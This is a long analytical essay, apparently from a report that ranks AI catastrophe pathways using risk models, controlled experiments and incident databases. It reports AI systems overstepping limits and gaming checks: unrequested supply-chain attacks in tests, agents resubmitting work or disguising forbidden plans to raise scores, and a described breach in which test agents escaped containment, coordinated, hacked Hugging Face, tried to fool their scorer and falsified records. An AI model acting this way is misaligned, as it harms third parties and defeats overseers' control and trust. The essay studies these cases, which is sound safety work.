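The method is easiest to apply to systems with separate parts. Analysts can divide a power grid into generators, lines and circuit breakers, find how often each one fails, and combine the rates, but they can't divide a neural network this way. Wisakanto and colleagues add that an AI system may discover ways to fail that its designers never considered. They compare the task to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

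Their framework therefore starts from a list of what a system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could affect. Assessors work forwards from these features to possible harms and backwards from harms to the features that could enable them. They record their assumptions and place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, each of which may span a factor of ten. A workbook then combines the results in a report card.

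This procedure makes it harder to ignore an unfashionable danger, but assessors may still miss some dangers, and broad bands reveal only large differences. In the invented tree, preventing attackers would reduce the total risk by 5.7 percentage points and preventing gradual loss would reduce it by 4.5. If one band ran from 1% to 10%, both figures would fall within it, and the assessors couldn't say which pathway mattered more. That may be the right answer when nobody knows the inputs to within a factor of ten. Other methods, including one based on "belief" and "plausibility", also replace a single probability with a range.

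Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models and comparing them. Two models may give very different estimates of expected damage but both rank one safeguard as more beneficial than another, which could be enough to make a decision. The researchers compare this approach to weather forecasting, where scientists average several models and give more weight to those with better track records, but AI catastrophe models have no track records. Their results may also match because their builders read the same papers and consulted the same experts, so matching results are more convincing when the models rest on different assumptions.

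The lack of records makes every AI risk model hard to validate. An insurer can check a flood model against past floods, but the catastrophes in these models haven't happened. Workshop participants suggested varying the inputs to see which ones change the result, and checking whether the ranking of pathways stays the same when different experts supply the numbers. These tests can expose a fragile ranking, but a model that leaves out an entire pathway could still pass them.

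Researchers can also test parts of a model. In an uplift study, for instance, they measure how much better novices do at a hacking task when given access to an AI system, and they can then compare the result with the model's estimate. Jackson and colleagues propose tracking the evidence behind each assumption and revising a model when something relevant happens, such as the release of a much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack. Testing is easiest for misuse, where people can attempt individual steps under controlled conditions. It is much harder for a slow loss of influence across a whole economy, so a model's estimate for misuse may be better tested than its estimate for gradual disempowerment.

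## What controlled experiments show about each pathway

Researchers can test some steps of a pathway under controlled conditions, but the tests measure different things. A capability test shows whether an AI system can do something, such as break into a computer network. A propensity test shows whether it does so without being asked. An uplift test measures how much access to the system helps people do harm.

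An AI takeover requires a system that is able to overpower people and also tries to. Misuse starts with a person who is already willing to cause harm, so what matters most is how much AI adds to that person's ability to do so. The risk from unreliable alignment work depends on whether AI can do research that is hard to check and whether reviewers catch its mistakes.

These results are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly. Suppose a model completes a simulated cyberattack in 60% of attempts, attacks without being asked in 2% of runs, and makes a novice 1.5 times as likely to build a weapon successfully. The 2% may be the most alarming figure if companies run the model a million times a day. The effect of the 1.5 times increase depends on how many novices try and how often they succeed without AI. If 1,000 people try and each has a 0.01% chance of success without AI, AI raises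 the expected number of successes from 0.1 to 0.15.

A capability result can also be evidence about several pathways. The UK's AI Security Institute tests hacking skill on cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry out a chain of steps. A criminal and a misaligned system could both use that skill, so a high score makes misuse and takeover more worrying without showing which is worse.

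### Random errors and purposeful ones

Misaligned AI might cause a catastrophe by competently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically in an important job. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure is more common. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the errors into bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance is how much the individual results scatter around that average. The total error is the bias squared plus the variance, and "error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the total error.

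Suppose a coding task has one test, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and a model passes it in 90% of attempts. The average score is 0.9, so the squared bias is 0.01. The variance is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. The total error is 0.10 and the error-incoherence is 90%. If the model failed every time, all the error would be bias and the error-incoherence would be zero.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. They answered science and general-knowledge questions, repaired software, and responded to questions about dispositions such as a survival instinct. In every setting, errors were more incoherent on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were much more incoherent but about as accurate as the shorter ones.

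The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. They tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest questions, but this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models of different sizes to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, which suggests that the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

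Hägele and colleagues infer that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their example, an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry and the plant melts down. They still worry about goals that developers train into a system by mistake, and they want more research on reward hacking, a form of specification gaming. On this view scheming would drop in the ranking, while accidents, which DeepMind's plan largely sets aside, would rise. (Barak's "hot mess" of combined social problems is something else.)

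*Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* was a quick response to this inference. In it, a forum user called RobertM complained that the paper's summary emphasised the settings where larger models were more incoherent, when incoherence stayed level or fell with size in most of the experiments. One of the paper's authors replied that this depends on how much weight each experiment gets. In their own blog post, the authors describe the relationship between model size and incoherence as "inconsistent".

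RobertM's objection to the measure is harder to answer. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it doesn't show how large or dangerous the errors are. A very capable model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score over 99% incoherent and could still do enormous damage. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. The measure also can't distinguish inability from intent, because the coding model that always fails gets the same score whether it can't solve the task or is failing deliberately.

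RobertM also argued that a schemer would look friendly while being measured. The author answered that scheming belongs on the bias side of the formula, because a schemer consistently causes an outcome people don't want. That is true once the schemer acts, but a benchmark would detect the bias only if the schemer acted during the benchmark, which it would try to avoid.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding about long reasoning. A short argument may support only one or two answers to a question, while a long one can make several seem plausible. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of the model. Comparing shorter and longer attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the single measure combines problems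 with different causes and fixes.

The researchers conceded part of this criticism. They agreed that "coherence" was a confusing word, since they had measured only whether errors match across separate attempts, not whether the errors within one attempt fit together. They also agreed that some of their writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence, and they revised the blog post. A commenter who defended the research called it extremely weak evidence that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming. It should probably be given no more weight than that when ranking the pathways.

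### Harmful actions that nobody requested

It matters a good deal whether errors fit together within a single attempt. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported on simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, before its release. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the scope of the assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this in 6.3% of runs. Testers had switched off one of the model's main safeguards, the filters that OpenAI uses to block dangerous hacking.

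Hägele and colleagues' formula oddly classifies most of the error in this result as "incoherent". If the right number of unrequested attacks is zero, Astra's total error is 0.292, of which 0.085 is squared bias and 0.207 is variance. Variance, which the formula counts as incoherence, therefore makes up about 71% of Astra's error, and it makes up 94% of Sol's. A system that completes an attack in three runs out of ten is inconsistent from run to run, but the steps within each completed attack all serve one end.

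The increase from 6.3% to 29.2% mixes propensity with capability, because only completed attacks count. The figures would look much the same if Sol rarely tried to attack as they would if both models started attacks in 30% of runs and Sol usually failed to finish. OpenAI would have made a model more inclined to attack in the first case, but only a more skilful one in the second, so the remedies would differ.

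The result is evidence for misaligned takeover because it shows a system doing serious unrequested harm, at least in simulation. It is weaker evidence for scheming, because a model might attack an outside target when that seems to help with its current task, without having any aim that lasts beyond the task. This would fit Barak's description of "bounded" misalignment. Incidents on real systems are better evidence of how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

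### Research by AI agents

Wentworth's argument that slop is the typical route to disaster depends on how AI performs when nobody can easily check its work. Two experiments from the summer of 2026 are relevant to this, and comparing them is useful because both mainly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents in one experiment succeeded at everything the researchers asked, while those in the other produced two papers that experts rejected.

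The successful agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) had a score to improve. They worked on ten problems that already had public benchmarks, including deception, flattery of users and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, and received a score. The agents shared their results and tried again.

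The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which is lower than an ordinary average when progress is uneven. A method that closes 90% of one gap and 10% of another scores 30% rather than 50%, and a method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero.

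The best methods reduced all ten failures, and most of the improvement seems real. It carried over to a benchmark the agents never saw and to models up to 4.7 times as large. In longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the originals on almost every problem.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems, giving each up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have been lucky.

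One smaller test comes closer to the plan that worries Bowkis and colleagues, in which each generation of AI helps align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples raised that version's score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. But Sonnet was trying to raise the score on this same audit, so some of the gain may be specific to it.

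A monitoring system detected cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan, and none of those attempts reached the top three. The agents and the monitor were both Opus 4.8, so the true rate could be higher if they share blind spots. According to the paper, these agents weren't trying hard to escape detection.

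*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions that came with no score to improve, and the agents failed. The questions were the central ones from two unpublished papers, one on the personas of language models and one on detecting when data no longer resemble what a model was trained on. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and extra computing power. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results as they would a submission to a leading conference. On a six-point scale, they gave one of the agents' papers a 2 and the other a 1.

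The two agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments, repairing faulty computing environments and writing complete papers, but they lacked judgement. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other tested a few ideas on limited data, found that they failed, and concluded that no idea of that kind could work, which one reviewer called "a huge leap". Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

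Each agent could ask another AI to review its drafts. That reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same problems as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of several outside review tools. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way.

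Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The study's core team includes Narayanan and Kapoor, and some of its members were already known for doubting that runaway superintelligence is imminent. The team discloses this possible bias in the paper and has published the reviews so that others can judge.

Together, the experiments support Wentworth's claim that success on checkable problems doesn't carry over to other problems. Opus 4.8 did well when a benchmark showed whether it was making progress and badly when it had to judge that itself. Chen and colleagues chose problems with benchmarks partly for this reason, and they say their results may not extend to open-ended research.

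But Wentworth's path to disaster also requires the bad research to look good, and in Kirgis and colleagues' study, human experts and AI reviewers both noticed the papers' flaws. That is fairly reassuring about today's agents but less so about later ones, because the graders had spent months on the same questions, and nobody will have that kind of experience with aligning a superintelligence. The study also can't show whether the AI reviewers recognise good work or reject everything, because both papers deserved rejection.

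An experiment on Wentworth's claim would have to measure how often experts accept research that contains a serious error, and test whether different agents make the same errors. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers from one model reduces variance roughly in proportion to the number of answers, but leaves bias unchanged. Suppose an agent's error consists of 0.20 variance and 0.05 squared bias. Averaging ten attempts reduces the variance to 0.02 but leaves the squared bias at 0.05, so the attempts share most of the remaining error. Bowkis and colleagues fear this sort of mistake, and running more copies of the agent would make people more confident in it.

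### Help for people who want to do harm

The best experiment on biological misuse is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to two groups. One could use only the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with their safety filters off. Participants received no instructions or advice on which materials to choose.

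Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. People with AI did somewhat better on several individual tasks, including cell culture, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. They also got further through the procedures, reaching 21 of 22 intermediate steps more often than the other group. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

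Hong and colleagues used a statistical model to combine the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit. So few people completed the sequence that the trial was too small for its main question. A trial like this would detect a doubling of the odds of completion only about 36% of the time.

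Experts and successful forecasters had expected 27% of the people with AI to finish and 12% of those without. They overestimated both how many novices would finish and how much AI would help. Any ranking of misuse that relied on mid-2025 models giving untrained people a virologist's skills should therefore be lower.

The result shouldn't lower estimates for other kinds of misuse by much. Trained biologists may gain more from AI because they can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions. The models have also improved a lot since the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials, which would be a serious obstacle for a terrorist.

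Persuasion experiments found a much larger effect. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, arranged 18,978 online conversations in which a person or an AI tried to change someone's mind, usually about a British policy question. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament, debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major competitions, and professional canvassers.

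| Human persuaders | Change in agreement they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Elite debaters still lost after two four-hour practice sessions with the AI that had beaten them. The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers forced it to write at human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. In a separate experiment, AI persuasion raised the amount people donated from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers.

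Five to ten months after the conversations, AI's influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' influence was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. The participants had volunteered for a paid survey and talked for a median of 14 minutes, which is more attention than most campaigns can expect. A single conversation therefore seems unlikely to change much, but nobody knows what years of regular conversation with AI would do.

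Like hacking, persuasion could contribute to several pathways. Fraudsters could use it, as could a leader trying to take power or an AI system trying to get its overseers to approve something. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that the companies that build persuasive AI could gain influence, because they can decide which positions it argues for. They also note that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with richer rivals. The experiments show that AI persuasion works, but the ranking of the pathways depends on who uses it.

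One of their findings is also relevant to unreliable research. The accuracy of a persuader's claims had almost no bearing on whether participants felt the persuader had made things up. The participants were members of the public judging policy arguments, so expert reviewers might do better, but the finding is still a reason not to rely on an impression of honesty.

### Pathways that are hard to test

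None of these experiments tests gradual disempowerment as a whole. In a laboratory trial, researchers can give AI to 77 people and withhold it from 76, but they can't do the same with the world's economies for 40 years to see which populations still control their governments. Smaller experiments can test parts of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, such as whether people defer to AI advice. But testing one part would miss how the parts reinforce one another, which is central to the argument.

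A trial can even give the wrong answer about structural risks, because randomised experiments normally rely on the assumption that treating one participant doesn't affect the others, and structural risks arise from those effects. A researcher who automated one of the two competing firms in the earlier example would see its earnings rise from 5 to 8. If the other firm then automated too, each would earn 2.

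Economists can compare countries or industries that adopt AI at different speeds. These comparisons are useful, but adoption speed is not randomly assigned, and early adopters probably differ in other ways. The comparisons also take a long time to produce results. If the process is irreversible, clear evidence might arrive only after people have lost the means to respond.

Seizures of power and AI-worsened war are somewhat easier to study. Researchers can test whether a model obeys an illegal order or whether an audit finds a hidden loyalty, and they can run war games with AI advisers. These experiments cover the AI's part in these pathways much better than the institutions' part, because researchers can't test whether soldiers and courts would resist a real coup.

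Ranking pathways by the available experiments favours the ones that are easy to test. Suppose two pathways each have a 10% chance of being a serious danger, and researchers can test only one. Their experiment gives an alarming result 80% of the time if the danger is serious and 20% if it isn't. An alarming result raises the tested pathway's probability to about 31%, and a reassuring one lowers it to about 3%. The untested pathway stays at 10% either way, so it should rank below the tested one after an alarming result and above it after a reassuring one.

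A lack of experiments on a pathway is not evidence that it is safe, and a count of alarming studies can mislead unless we also consider how many studies were possible. Hong and colleagues' trial shows that testing can also lower a pathway's rank, since its results make misuse by novices look less urgent. No comparable experiment has tested gradual disempowerment, and that gap does not strengthen the case for ranking it highly.

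Automated research could make the imbalance worse. Chen and colleagues note that their agents have nothing to improve against when a failure has no benchmark. They also note that some failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, which makes experiments on them slow. If agents do a growing share of safety research, measurable failures will receive much more of it than the others. They suggest training a model to predict the failures of the next generation of AI from those of earlier ones, so that people could build benchmarks in time. That might help with misaligned systems, because earlier generations leave records. It is hard to see an equivalent for a society losing control of its institutions for the first time, because there would be no earlier cases to train on.

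## What incidents and real use show about each pathway

Incidents are better evidence than experiments of how AI fails in practice, because researchers don't choose the conditions. But an incident is recorded only if somebody notices the harm, connects it to AI and reports it, which is far more likely for some pathways than for others.

### What the databases count

The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, a public collection that accepts reports from anyone. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), an incident in the database is an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system. Its numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026.

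The tracker behind the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* uses a language model to sort 1,600 of these incidents by cause and type of harm. The current version ranks malicious actors first among its risk categories, followed by the failures and limitations of AI systems, and tags about half of all incidents as intentional. In an earlier edition of the *AI Incident Tracker*, malicious actors accounted for 35% of incidents overall and 57% of those from 2025, while AI failures and limitations accounted for 22% overall. Of the 426 incidents with malicious actors, 329 were scams or targeted manipulation.

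The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It scans the news automatically and lists about 19,349 incidents and hazards. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm, so the entries for 24 November 2026 include a London protest against advanced AI and a Greek company's plan for a defence subsidiary. The monitor labels events by industry and type of harm, not by pathway.

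*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) groups the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. Scams and impersonation account for 27 and political influence operations for 25. Another 19 involve errors in legal filings, journalism and other formal records, 11 involve AI agents and cybersecurity, and only five concern jobs, prices or other economic harms. Ranking the pathways by these counts would put misuse far ahead of the rest and gradual disempowerment near the bottom.

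### What the counts leave out

Before a harm becomes a database entry, somebody must detect it, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it. The database's maintainers must then pick up the report and judge it to be in scope. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes these six steps as filters whose biases multiply. Suppose a scam has an 80% chance of passing each filter and a slower, less obvious harm has a 50% chance. About 26% of the scams would reach the database, compared with 1.6% of the slower harms. If both were equally common, the database would contain about 17 times as many scams as slower harms.

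Some harms don't happen at a specific moment that someone could report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that subtle persuasion and growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a discrete event. The same is true when a population slowly loses influence over its government.

Trends are unreliable too. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, found that reports to the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Part of such a rise may come from public interest in AI, since more attention produces more reports (*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, 2026). Editors also influence the totals. Atherton noticed manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo and searched the local press for earlier cases. The resulting cluster does not show how common such videos are in Kosovo, and he warns readers not to treat his groups as frequencies.

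Counting also gives every incident the same weight. Atherton's list counts a scam that used an AI-generated picture of a missing puppy as one incident, the same as a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school in which an AI-enabled targeting system was reportedly implicated. Ten thousand small frauds might cost more than that strike, but a defence ministry would learn nothing from them about its targeting systems.

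No database contains an AI catastrophe of the kind this ranking covers, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if the annual risk were 26%, there would be a 5% chance of going ten years without one. The early years of the record also provide little evidence about much more capable systems.

Finally, most entries don't contain enough information to establish a cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) found that existing reports lack the activity logs and system details that an investigator would need. The labels "intentional" and "system failure" are therefore often guesses based on news stories. The public record is far more detailed for one incident in 2026.

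### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the breach. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) gave a separate account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

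The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they must break into test software through one specified weakness. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability and relied on isolating them from the internet. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 remain unsolved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

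In May, agents in training runs began leaving each other messages in a shared service that was meant only to supply software. By 26 May, some of them had used it to reach the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about similar activity in an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that the run could continue. The service crashed on 4 July. OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it, took it offline, and blocked the route they had used. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents found a new way to exchange messages and another way to reach the internet.

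About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone joined the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in the attack. Between 11 and 13 July they entered Hugging Face's production systems and copied some private code and data. OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the breach.

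Accounts of the motive differ. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents were looking for answers to their test, and OpenAI's report also describes a search for solutions. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the correct answers. The agents had also read a paper about the benchmark and concluded that the automated scorer would reject an answer found in the wrong way. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked so that the agents could fool it. The scorer made no such check, and the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they already had.

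Trying to defeat the scorer is more worrying than searching for answers, which ends once the agents find them, because it is an attempt to defeat oversight, even if the overseer here was only a program. The agents' written reasoning also shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical.

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information, and they couldn't query the research model that did most of the work. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six of these were close to questions METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the misconduct. None of the seven covered whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is the most important question for anyone estimating the risk of takeover.

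### Misalignment, a containment mistake or competition

If the breach is classified as misalignment, it is evidence for one premise of the takeover argument, that training can give capable systems aims their developers didn't intend. OpenAI reviewed the training runs and found support for this classification. Training had rewarded some agents for getting around the limits of their tasks, and this behaviour became more common as training continued. DeepMind's reviewers would call this behaviour specification gaming.

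The case also weakens Barak's argument that one AI can monitor another because the two share no secret goal. These agents shared no secret goal beyond passing the test, yet more than 90% of those already active on the board joined the attack. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Agents were also more likely to use the board when they reasoned for longer, so longer reasoning led to coordinated misconduct here, not just the scattered errors that Hägele and colleagues measured.

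The agents' behavior is much weaker evidence of scheming in Carlsmith's sense, because they were trying to pass a test and neither report describes a plan to gain power later. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified records of what an agent had done. But these falsifications were small trials aimed at the automated scorer, whereas a schemer would have been more concerned about the humans.

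Someone could instead call the breach a containment mistake, because OpenAI ran agents with strong hacking skills and few safeguards in an environment with a weak point it already knew about. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the signals OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In early tests, the instructions and software that surround its commercial products also cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

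On this reading, the case supports the accounts in which a moderately capable AI gets past an incompetent institution, and it is evidence against DeepMind's confidence in ordinary safety engineering. It is weaker evidence about future superintelligence, because a well-run laboratory could have prevented the same breach with the same model.

The two readings agree on the facts. The breach required both agents that would attack and a containment system that would fail, like the inputs to an AND gate in a fault tree, so an analyst can attribute 100% of it to either misalignment or containment. The choice between readings matters more for predictions. If later models become harder to contain, better engineering will help less and less, and the misalignment reading will be more useful. The containment reading will be more useful if companies can keep strengthening containment faster than models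 learn to escape it.

The third reading is that competition led to the breach. A company competing with rivals has reasons to restart testing two days after finding that its agents had taken over an internal service, and to train on tasks that nobody has checked properly. OpenAI writes that its controls balanced security against usefulness for research. If pressure from rivals determined that balance, the breach is evidence of structural risk, and a better-aligned model at one company would not fix the underlying problem.

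There is little published evidence for this reading, and a laboratory with no rivals might also want its results quickly. Testing it would require records of what staff proposed, what managers decided, and whether either group mentioned competitors. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation, so their report can't confirm this reading or rule it out.

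For several days, the public evidence would also have fitted a fourth classification, misuse. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If OpenAI had never traced the attack to its own tests, a database might now list it as the work of a malicious actor. The case is still relevant to misuse because criminals could deliberately organise agents in the same way. OpenAI calls such attacks a credible near-term threat.

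### Other breaches, with and without a human attacker

At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the test environments were misconfigured, which fits the containment reading well. The disclosure also means that the problem in the Hugging Face case wasn't limited to one company.

The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar experience on a smaller scale. In 122 test runs with live internet access, it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs, or 8% of runs. With a sample of this size, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 14%. The institute can calculate a rate because it knows how many runs went well, which an incident database doesn't record. Competition between companies may have shaped the models the institute tested, but it can't explain why the institute's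 own tests went wrong, since the institute is a government body with no product to sell.

The clearest contrast is an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The company attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Any classification would count this as misuse, because the attack would not have happened without the human operators. A better-aligned model might have refused, but a model that only obeyed its users more reliably would have helped the attackers more.

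An entry in the OECD's monitor for 24 November 2026 cites Italy's national cybersecurity agency and describes attacks in which autonomous AI agents compromised Italian organisations and critical infrastructure. The monitor's summaries are machine-written, so this one needs confirmation, but it is consistent with the trend in the earlier cases.

The espionage campaign and the Hugging Face breach look similar in how autonomously the AI acted, but they are opposites in who wanted the attack to happen. Ranking cyber incidents by how much the AI did on its own would therefore move the espionage campaign towards misalignment without good reason.

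### Disempowerment in real conversations

Gradual disempowerment produces few incidents, so researchers have looked for signs of it in ordinary AI use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, is the largest such study. It used a privacy-preserving method to analyse about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Two of its four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

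Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations with "situational disempowerment potential", meaning that they could lead the user to believe false things about the world, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. Examples include an AI assuring someone that they are the victim of a conspiracy, and an AI writing a complete message to a partner that the user sends unchanged.

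The severe forms were rare. Roughly one conversation in 1,300 showed a severe risk of distorted beliefs, one in 2,100 of distorted value judgements, and one in 6,000 of distorted actions. But on a service with 100 million conversations a day, one in 1,300 would still be about 77,000 a day. Milder forms appeared in about one in 50 to one in 70 conversations. Rates were highest when people discussed relationships and other personal matters, and they had risen over time.

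The study measures a risk to individuals, while Kulveit and colleagues are worried about institutions. Either risk can occur without the other. If every user got honest, respectful advice but AI had replaced most workers, officials and soldiers, Sharma and colleagues' measure would be close to zero, yet the public would have lost the influence over governments that it gets from strikes, taxes and other means. Conversely, many users could depend on a chatbot for decisions about their love lives while elections and labour markets worked much as they do now.

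The sample has the same limitation because it comes from a consumer chat service, whereas firms replace workers mostly through business software. The study also detects potential harm from conversation text, and usually can't show what the user did afterwards.

Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential, a result that connects individuals to institutions. A company that trained its models on those ratings would push them towards such conversations, and a company that refused to might lose customers. Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of pressure across an economy, while this result comes from one product.

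### How far small incidents predict large ones

Aviation investigators learn from near misses because a near miss often involves all but one of the failures that would have caused a crash. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) notes that aviation also has mature systems for reporting near misses confidentially, while the reporting systems in healthcare AI and content moderation are less standardised. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls incident analysis in AI safety "nascent". So the case for extrapolating from small AI incidents to large ones depends mostly on whether they share a mechanism.

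How well small misuse incidents predict larger ones depends on the weapon. A criminal who extorts one company with an AI agent could attack fifty with the same tools, so small cyberattacks are a reasonable guide to larger ones. Fraud is a poor guide to bioterrorism because a swindler wants money and needs a convincing voice or video, while a terrorist needs laboratory skill and materials. The 329 cases of fraud and manipulation in MIT's older figures therefore add almost nothing to the estimated risk of an engineered pandemic.

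Misaligned takeover could come from systems that pursue a score by any means or from schemers, and incidents are a good predictor only for the score-seeking systems. The Hugging Face breach is a small example of what such systems can do, and more persistent models could cause larger breaches. Schemers would avoid small incidents, so there might be few to observe. A year with few incidents would therefore be reassuring about score-seeking systems but should hardly change anyone's view of the risk from schemers.

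There are better precedents for unreliable alignment work than the catastrophe stories suggest. Atherton's 19 failures in formal records include a court filing by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell and a South African government white paper. Both reportedly contained AI errors that professionals had let through. But errors of judgement about a future AI system would be much harder to find than these, which were mostly invented citations and quotations that anyone can check.

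A closer precedent is the investigation of the breach itself. Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand very long transcripts and too little time to read them, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. A third described an agent's plainly deceptive behaviour without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators say they had to defer substantially to these agents and couldn't rule out that some of them lied. This real safety investigation came very close to what Bowkis and colleagues fear, though the investigators knew about the problem and reported it.

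Past incidents provide only limited evidence about seizures of power and AI-worsened war. Influence operations show that political actors use AI, but not whether soldiers or officials would resist a coup. A single strike on a school doesn't show how a crisis between nuclear powers would develop. Gradual disempowerment may never produce a small-scale version of itself, because the danger comes from the combination of many changes that are harmless separately.

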